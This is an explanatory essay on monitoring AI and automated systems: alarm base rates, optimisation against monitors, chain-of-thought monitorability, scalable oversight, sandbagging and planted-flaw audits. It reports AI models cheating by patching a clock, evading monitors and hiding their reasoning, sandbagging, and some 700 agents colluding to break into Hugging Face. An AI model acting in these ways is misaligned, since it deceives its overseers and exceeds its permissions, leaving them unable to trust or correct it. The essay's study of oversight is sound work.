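In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) reached a similar figure for software that detects break-ins to computer networks. He assumed a small network with a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions that each affect ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be true with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% with a rate of one in 1,000. Axelsson doubted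 that real detectors could achieve the lower rate while still catching at least half of the intrusions. His inputs were plausible guesses, as he acknowledged, but the result doesn't depend much on their exact values.

Axelsson's main worry was that a security officer who gets mostly false alarms will learn to ignore all alarms. He cites security experts who say the best time to get past an ordinary alarm system is during the day, when false alarms have made the staff careless. A drop in the share of alerts that are confirmed, or in the time spent on each alert, is therefore an early warning of this carelessness.

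Changing what the monitor counts as a case can make its alerts much more reliable. Suppose the 10 million orders come from 1,000 traders, and one trader sent all 100 abusive orders. If the monitor judges each trader's whole day, the base rate is one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000. With the same detection and false alarm rates, it would raise about one false alert a day. But it may not keep those rates, because judging a day's trading is a different task from judging an order.

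### Nobody has optimised the system against the monitor

Suppose a firm tries out 1,000 abusive trading strategies on a copy of the monitor, which detects 99% of them. The firm drops the 990 that trigger alarms and uses the other ten. The monitor now detects none of the strategies in use, although nobody has changed it.

The firm doesn't have to intend any of this. If its engineers train an algorithm to make money and penalise it for every alert, training favours whatever earns money without triggering alerts, which could be honest trading or abuse that the monitor misses.

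Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), found a theoretical version of this problem in a common method for controlling AI systems. Developers train a system to earn a reward, but limit how far its behaviour may depart from a trusted reference, often a model that predicts what a trusted person or system would do. Because such a model is uncertain, it has to give some probability to unusual behaviour that the trusted party would never choose. A sufficiently capable system can look for behaviour of this kind that earns a high reward, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the limit then stops being reliable. They consider current systems too weak to show the full effect, but when they trained a language model, the results suggested that the problem is relevant in practice.

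An exact rule with trustworthy data is harder to get around. A correct limiter will block any order that would take the holding above 1,000 units, however the trading algorithm was trained. But the algorithm could build up the same risk by buying a different asset whose price moves with the first, which the rule doesn't cover. Keeping a second monitor out of training is one way to detect such behaviour. If alerts from the first monitor fall while those from the second stay the same, the system has probably adapted to the first monitor without becoming safer.

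### Must a monitor be as complex as what it watches?

Two results from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, seem to imply that simple monitors can't control complex systems. The older is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" means the number of different states something can be in.

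Suppose a machine faces 12 possible disturbances and its regulator has three possible responses. Suppose also that, if the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, the outcomes are different. Each outcome can then result from at most three of the disturbances, one for each response. There must therefore be at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes, and to guarantee a single outcome the regulator would need 12 responses. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, gives the law in the form

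V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, disturbances and responses. K stands for buffering, which is whatever absorbs disturbances without the regulator's help, as thick walls do for the temperature of a house.

People often cite a stronger version, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Heylighen and Joslyn point out that this version omits K and is false in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. These are usually enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment.

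An order limiter also has only two responses, passing an order or blocking it. It can still handle millions of different bad orders, because nothing happens when any of them is blocked. The assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes doesn't hold here. The law is also only about the number of responses, not how hard it is to choose between them. For example, no algorithm solves the halting problem, even though the only possible answers are yes and no.

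The other result is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby (1970) prove in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They consider a system whose state S varies at random. A regulator chooses an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so R is a function of S.

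To prove this, suppose that, in some state, an optimal regulator chooses at random between two actions that lead to different outcomes. If it instead always chose the action that leads to whichever of the two outcomes is more likely overall, the outcome would be more predictable, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore choose at random only between actions that lead to the same outcome, and in that case it could pick the same action every time.

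Conant and Ashby's result is much weaker than their title claims. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, although they call these unnecessarily complex. *Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls the result "almost trivial" and notes that the supposed model is just a policy, a rule for choosing actions. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that a regulator that takes the same action in every state can satisfy the theorem, although it contains no information about the system. A good regulator in this sense only has to make the outcome predictable, so a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would count as one.

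The theorem also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. An ordinary thermostat measures the outcome, the room's temperature, and not the weather that disturbs it. Richard Kennaway, commenting on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, argued that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to thermostats or any other feedback controller. Others replied that it could still apply if one treats each moment separately. Conant and Ashby also thought their theorem covered feedback.

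Later researchers have tried to prove something closer to the original claim. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth considers a regulator that has to store information before it knows which of many tasks it will face. If every difference in the system's state would change the best action in at least one task, and the regulator stores no more than it needs, it must store everything its observations reveal about the state. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But these beliefs can be trivial, which explains how very simple devices can regulate complicated surroundings.

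None of these results shows that a monitor must be as complex as the system it monitors. Wentworth's version suggests that a monitor needs a detailed model when it must be ready to answer many different questions about the system. A monitor that checks one fixed rule may need to store only a few totals, but one that must recognise any harmful behaviour, including unlisted kinds, may need to represent much of what the system could do.

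### Limiting what the system can do

Ashby's inequality also implies that if a monitor can't have more responses, the people in charge can instead reduce V(D), the variety of disturbances, which here are the things the watched system might do. Suppose a trading algorithm can trade 50 assets, using five types of order and 10,000 possible sizes. Ignoring prices, it can send 2.5 million different orders and about 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> different sequences of three. If it may trade only one asset, with one type of order and ten sizes, it can send only 1,000 sequences of three. This restriction greatly helps a monitor that looks for suspicious combinations of orders, though it makes little difference to one that checks each order's size.

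A restriction can also remove the need for a difficult judgement. Without evidence of intent, a monitor couldn't tell whether a trader had an honest reason for cancelling an order within a tenth of a second. If the exchange made every order stay open for at least one second, no such cancellation could happen, and the exchange would only have to check the time. The rule would hurt honest market makers, who cancel quickly to avoid trading at outdated prices. They would probably protect themselves by offering worse prices to everyone.

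The same approach makes a road vehicle easier to check. A shuttle limited to 15 km/h can brake to a stop in about a metre and a half, or in less than four metres if it first takes half a second to recognise a hazard. On a fenced route, its checker could stop it for any solid object a few metres ahead, without identifying the object or predicting what it will do. But the shuttle would be far less useful than a car that can drive anywhere.

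## How well do people and AI models monitor AI systems?

Simple rules can't cover every way that a self-driving car or an AI system that writes software can go wrong, so operators often rely on a person or another AI model to notice failures. Psychologists have measured how well people do this kind of monitoring since the 1940s, but most measurements of AI monitors are only a few years old.

### Long watches and rare signals

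During the Second World War, radar operators hunting submarines seemed to miss more signals the longer they kept watch. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a clock. Its pointer moved around a blank dial one step per second, and observers had to press a key when it took a double step, which happened 12 times in each half-hour. Mackworth reported in 1948 that observers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, and 26% to 28% in each later half-hour. About 0.7% of the steps (12 in 1,800) were double, which is much higher than the rate of dangerous failures in most systems that people rely on.

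In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to leave people monitoring machines. Designers automate a task because they think operators do it unreliably, then have the operators watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and an up-to-date picture of the process, which operators normally get from running it themselves. If the designers chose a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person in the time available, a person can't check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need help, may need the most investment in operator training.

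Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 by having 80 students fly a simulated aircraft and respond to readings on its gauges. Half also had a computer aid that reported these readings and recommended responses. The researchers told this half the gauges were always right and the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report something, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

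The aid in this experiment was itself a monitor, so the result matters for any plan to have a person back up an AI monitor. Suppose the AI monitor misses 5% of violations and a person working alone misses 3%. If their misses were independent, they would together miss 0.15%. But if the person misses 41% of what the monitor fails to flag, as these students did, they together miss about 2%. That is slightly better than the person alone, but nearly 14 times the rate they would have if their misses were independent.

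### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

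| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects an object about 350 feet ahead |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now see the pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The system never classified the pedestrian correctly, switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing the road. When it finally detected that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay for whenever avoiding a crash would take very hard braking, in case the alarm was false, and relied on the operator to act if the danger was real. Uber had also switched off the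 car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a video throughout. Tempe is not a pure case of the effect Mackworth measured, because she chose to play a video rather than losing concentration during a long watch. But the NTSB considered her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that seldom fails. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the research the NTSB reviewed shows that people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer.

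Nobody was effectively monitoring the operator either. Uber had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. When testing resumed, it restored the second operator and the factory-fitted braking, and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. Checking where someone is looking is much simpler than judging whether they understand the traffic, although a person can look at the road without paying attention to it.

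### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites. Many agents ask the user's permission before they do anything risky. In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This may be a sensible use of their time, but it relies more on them noticing problems unprompted, and the figures don't show whether they interrupted the right actions.

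A careful reviewer can still have a high approval rate. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, researchers have to know which requests are harmful. In a controlled study in 2025, Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people use agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents worked well when the plan was good and the user was involved in carrying it out, but users easily misplaced their trust in plans that only looked plausible.

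European law will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and malfunctions;
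- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some uses in policing and border control.

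Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate, and an overseer can have most of the knowledge and powers it lists and still fail. The Tempe operator had received training, understood the driving system and could take control at any moment. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since the students in Skitka and her colleagues' study made errors even after being warned that the aid could be wrong. A company could test its overseers with planted failures, as it would test a software monitor.

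### What a chain of thought adds

An AI monitor is usually a language model instructed to read the record of another model's work and flag anything suspicious. It doesn't get tired or bored, and it can read every record instead of a sample. Its performance depends heavily on what the record contains.

A monitor of actions gets the agent's commands, the responses to them and the final answer. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program run faster than is possible, and passes the speed test by altering the program's clock. The monitor may have to find one changed line among hundreds and recognize it as a trick. Many leading models also write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text produced before they answer or act. In one of OpenAI's tests with an impossible task, the chain of thought contained the words "monkey patching time within solution is arguably cheating". A monitor that reads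 this doesn't need to work out the trick. Such text from a trading algorithm could also provide the evidence of intent that order records lack.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, gives two reasons why it can be informative to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as text. Models often write down their reasoning even when they don't have to, and some tasks are too hard for them to do without it. The second reason follows from the design of the transformer, which nearly all leading language models use. A transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards through the stack. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it out as text and reads it back. Any sufficiently long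 sequence of steps that depend on one another therefore has to pass through the chain of thought.

A model's chain of thought won't necessarily reveal misbehaviour. The model could do the incriminating part of its reasoning within its layers and write only the harmless part, or use words in a way that people can't decode. Korbak and colleagues think current models write mostly readable reasoning because they first learned language from human text. They also accept that some dangerous actions may need very little reasoning, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

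They describe four ways in which developers could lose this view of a model's reasoning:

1. Much of the later training rewards a model only for correct results. With enough of it, the model's reasoning may drift away from readable English, because nothing rewards it for being readable.
2. Developers may train the chain of thought directly, for instance to be shorter or contain nothing offensive, and so teach the model to leave out things that still affect its decisions.
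3. Training that makes final answers look good may also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Developers who use a monitor to find and repair flaws in their training may gradually select for models that the monitor doesn't catch.
4. New designs may let models do long reasoning internally, without writing any text.

Some of these changes could have benefits. Training the reasoning directly might make a model safer, for example, so Korbak and colleagues don't recommend keeping reasoning readable in every case. They ask developers to measure how much readability a change would remove and to take that into account.

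### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. *Monitorability* here means how accurately a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated. It depends on both the agent and the monitor, because a clear record doesn't help a monitor that can't understand it.

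The paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, scores a monitor by multiplying its detection rate by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that decides by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags every case scores zero. Unlike some common measures, the score doesn't change merely because misbehaviour becomes rarer, so researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates. But it doesn't show how many alerts will be correct in practice, because that depends on how common misbehaviour is.

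For many of the tests, Guan and colleagues first had to establish why a model acted as it did. Suppose they add a hint that the answer to a multiple-choice question is D, and the model answers D. It may have followed the hint or reached D by itself. They therefore run each question with and without the hint. If the model answers D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it, the hint accounts for at least 60 of every 85 D answers, or 71%. A monitor gets the full detection score if it reports the hint's influence in at least 71% of the D answers given with the hint. This standard may be lenient. A model that follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options would also answer D 85% of the time, but the hint would be responsible for 94% of those answers.

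Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that read only actions and answers, and monitors that read all of these generally did best. Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor, and further reinforcement learning didn't make them noticeably harder to monitor in the two large training runs OpenAI examined. Monitoring failed most clearly when an agent claimed to have finished a task even though its tools didn't work. This fits Korbak and colleagues' caveat, because a model needs hardly any reasoning to tell a simple lie.

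A less expensive method is to have a language model rate the reasoning text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rates legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The models it tested scored well, but nobody had given them a reason to hide anything.

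### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced on 3 September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in the company's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. Its system card, the report on tests that OpenAI publishes with a model, calls the decrease "substantial". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra scored significantly lower than Sol at most lengths of output. This suggests that longer reasoning, which had been the main way to make a model easier to monitor, wouldn't make up the difference alone.

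When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from such tests, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. But according to the parts of the system card reproduced in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, monitorability also decreased in OpenAI's standard evaluations, which include conditions in which nobody encouraged the model to hide anything.

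OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. This is some evidence that Astra behaves better, but flags are a poor measure when misbehaviour may have become harder to detect. If a monitor's detection rate fell from 90% to 45%, flags for real misbehaviour would halve even if the model behaved as before.

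In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI treated models' lack of control over their reasoning as good news, because a model that can't choose what to write in its reasoning can't easily keep things out of it. Astra was a reversal here too, scoring 60.9% for controllability compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to the news site Forkast.

Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times and so can do more reasoning before it writes anything. The experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,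 to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

### When the watched model is more capable

Developers often want a weaker model that they trust to oversee a stronger one that they don't. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how the chance that the oversight succeeds falls as the gap in general ability between the two models grows. The paper measured general ability by Elo rating, a system from chess. Language models' ratings are based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and a gap of 400 points means that voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times in 11.

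The researchers had models play four games as overseer or adversary, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. If the overseer's rating is G and the adversary's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>).

They then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability. For an adversary whose general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's, the lines give the following estimates:

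| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group identify the secret enemy among its members | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is the least impressive because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas a random player would almost never win the other three games.

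The low figure for planted faults needs careful interpretation, because stronger models won more often as adversaries mainly by planting more faults that worked. Their working faults were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. In debate and the wargames, greater general ability improved the overseers but hardly changed the adversaries, so a better overseer would help in those settings.

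The estimates already allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so extra steps help only if the game favours the overseer. Suppose overseer and adversary ratings both rise one-for-one with general ability, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able adversary. A direct check on a model 400 points more able succeeds 50% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between the two, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Without the overseer's advantage, a direct check succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps both succeed only 6% of the time.

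All these percentages are extrapolations from simple games. The researchers told the models to deceive, the planted faults were often obvious to people, and voters' preferences are an imperfect measure of ability. The percentages also don't apply to monitors that can read the stronger model's reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor caught more when it reasoned more, and that the extra reasoning helped more if the monitor could read the watched model's chain of thought. A drop in monitorability like Astra's would reduce this advantage just as the watched models become more capable.

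### Models that share mistakes

An AI monitor may also have the same blind spots as the model it monitors. A simple way to measure this is to compare how often two models agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, with how often they would agree by chance. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 90%, that is 8 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, and their similarity is 8/18, or 0.44. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to account for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

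Researchers had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%, so the judge overrated both and ranked them in the wrong order. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were.

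Choosing a monitor from another developer may help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They studied only multiple-choice tests, and the models date from early 2025 or before. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a larger study by Elliot Kim and colleagues later that year, also found that more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even across developers. On one set of tests with four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time.

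This evidence concerns mistakes about facts and problems, but monitoring is a different task. A model could make the same chemistry mistake as another model and still recognise its attempt to delete a log file. The risk is greatest when the monitor has to judge whether work is correct, such as when reviewing subtle code, because it may accept the same wrong answer.

### What AI monitoring costs

OpenAI monitors all the work Astra does with tools for outside customers, "with significant compute cost". The cost of monitoring depends on the monitor's size, how much it writes and how often it has to give a verdict. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, over 100 actions, and reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one. If a monitor of the same size reads the finished record and writes a 2,000-token assessment, it costs as much as writing 22,000 tokens, or 22% of the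 cost of the agent's writing.

But by then the agent has already acted. If the monitor has to approve each action first and writes 2,000 tokens each time, its assessments alone cost twice as much as the agent's writing. Rereading the whole record before each action raises the total to about 12 times the cost of the agent's writing, but storing the results of earlier reading avoids most of the rereading. A monitor that costs a tenth as much per token would then bring the total back to about 22% of the cost of the agent's writing, but OpenAI found that smaller and less capable models generally make worse monitors.

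A developer can also use extra computation to make the agent easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can come close to a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation and any loss of ability a "monitorability tax". Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped, especially when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the replies. The replies alone were less useful because the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their answers. A developer can save computation by asking these questions only in suspicious cases.

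## What does it take to audit a frontier AI model from outside?

OpenAI's monitors report to OpenAI. Customers, insurers and governments that rely on a frontier model (one of the most capable available) may also want an outsider to check it. An outside audit starts with an agreement on its scope and standard. The auditor then gets access, tests the model, examines the company's records and staff, reaches a conclusion and publishes it. The auditor depends on the developer at every step.

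### Scope and standard

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They want auditors to examine the whole company, not only the models it sells, because a model can do damage before its release. In July 2026, for example, agents OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

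To set the scope of an audit, the auditor needs the company's internal safety policies and a list of the models its staff use. Without these, an outsider can still test a released model against the company's public promises. For example, anyone with an account can check a claim that a chatbot refuses to write malware. But with only that access, they can't check a claim that only 20 employees can copy the weights, or find out whether the company uses a more capable model internally.

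Short timetables also limit what an audit can cover, as happened when SecureBio assessed Astra. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release.

### Access

Each kind of access lets the auditor answer different questions:

| Access | What the auditor can do with it | What the auditor still can't establish |
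|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Measure how the model responds to chosen inputs | Why it responds that way |
| Weights | Examine the model's inner workings, attack it more effectively, train it further | Where a behaviour came from |
| Training data and methods | Trace a behaviour to a likely cause, design tests to fit | What the model has done in use |
| Internal logs and staff | Reconstruct what the model did and what the company knew | Anything that nobody recorded or remembers |

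Cen and Alur favour black-box access as a minimum partly because it provides evidence about the system itself rather than a description of it. That evidence is only useful if the developer doesn't change the model afterwards. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to see how models act when the models believe they are unobserved.

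Developers have good reason to protect a model's weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that the company can't share directly. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should always disclose what access they had, because nobody can interpret their results otherwise. A finding of no dangerous behaviour is much weaker evidence from an auditor who had a chat account for four days than from one who could retrain the model.

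### Testing, and searching for planted flaws

Researchers can measure how well auditors test models by planting a flaw in a model and asking the auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model in 2025, and that three of the four teams that investigated the model found it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that went much worse for the auditors. They had to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals what it can do. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags could be released to the public with too few. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, two that performed below their real ability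 on some tests and three that were harmless. A "blue team" of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. They could question the models and inspect their inner workings, but not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, which had other oddities. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but classified only two of the five models correctly.

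Being allowed to train the models helped more than that score suggests. Training on one correct test answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability. But an auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need that proof. Taylor and colleagues caution that these artificial sandbaggers may be easier to restore than a model that learned to sandbag on its own. The exercise also involved only one blue team and a few models, so it can't provide a general detection rate.

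AuditBench, the most extensive successor to these exercises, has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. To make repeated audits practical, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as the auditor. The agent wrote up to 25,000 tokens while investigating each model, then made ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any was right. They repeated the audit 16 times for every combination of model and tools.

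With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful extra tool, which had a second AI model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0% and needed no access to the weights. Tools that examined the models' inner workings helped with some models and made the results worse with others. The agent's success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, averaging 51.3% across all the tools with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest.

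This doesn't necessarily contradict Casper and colleagues' case for access to the weights, because the value of that access depends on the flaw and on whether the auditor has the tools and skill to use it. Several of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, where black-box access is enough. The agent was also poor at using its tools. In one case, a tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, a strong clue to the planted behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue. For sandbagging, training the models helped the human auditors more than anything else they tried.

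Planting a behaviour was much more reliable than finding one. For each AuditBench behaviour, software generated either 6,000 sample conversations or 40,000 documents, and the researchers trained a small addition to the model on them. All 56 resulting models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did. The agent's investigations were also automatic, but without the best tools most failed, even with ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check a guess against the evidence but hard to come up with the right one.

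Real flaws could be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours leave clearer traces inside a model than behaviours that emerge throughout its training. Real flaws could also be easier to find, because people may not have tried to hide them.

### Examining records and staff

Tests of a model can't show whether the company followed its own safety procedures or ignored an earlier warning. To find out, the auditor needs training records, logs of the model's use inside the company, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. Without them, the auditor can only draw conclusions about the behaviour of the model the company supplied.

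Even complete records can be hard to audit. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. A single researcher ran ten AI safety experiments, each once honestly and then at least once more with deliberate flaws meant to change its main conclusion. The resulting 22 records went to 25 human auditors, who completed 104 audits of 90 minutes each. The auditors had the final reports, the code and a log of file changes and commands. They could also use AI assistants and rerun experiments with as much computation as they wanted.

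A randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged record had a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen audit of an honest record 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human auditors fully identified a flaw in only 17% of their chances to do so, and 16 of the 33 flaws were not even partly identified by any of them. The best AI auditor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32% without running any experiments, though its lead over the human auditors could be due to chance.

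Ninety minutes is very little time to check a project that could have taken up to two weeks. The auditors' scores rose between the first half-hour and the last, so a longer audit might have done better, but the rise was small and uncertain. More auditors would probably help. With half marks for a partial diagnosis, a single audit scored 22% on average, two audits together 34%, and all the audits of a record together 47%. The combined scores assume that someone can tell the correct diagnoses from the wrong ones.

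### The Hugging Face investigation

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders examine what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of three investigators, two from METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

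The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million tokens, or a little over 2 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly 100 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore used AI agents for most of the analysis. This took about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or about $22,000 per investigator per day on site. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and nine of its researchers answered questions.

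The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to cheat. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The evidence for this came largely from the agents' chains of thought and their messages to one another. Someone with only Hugging Face's server records might have documented the break-in, but would have had trouble explaining why it happened.

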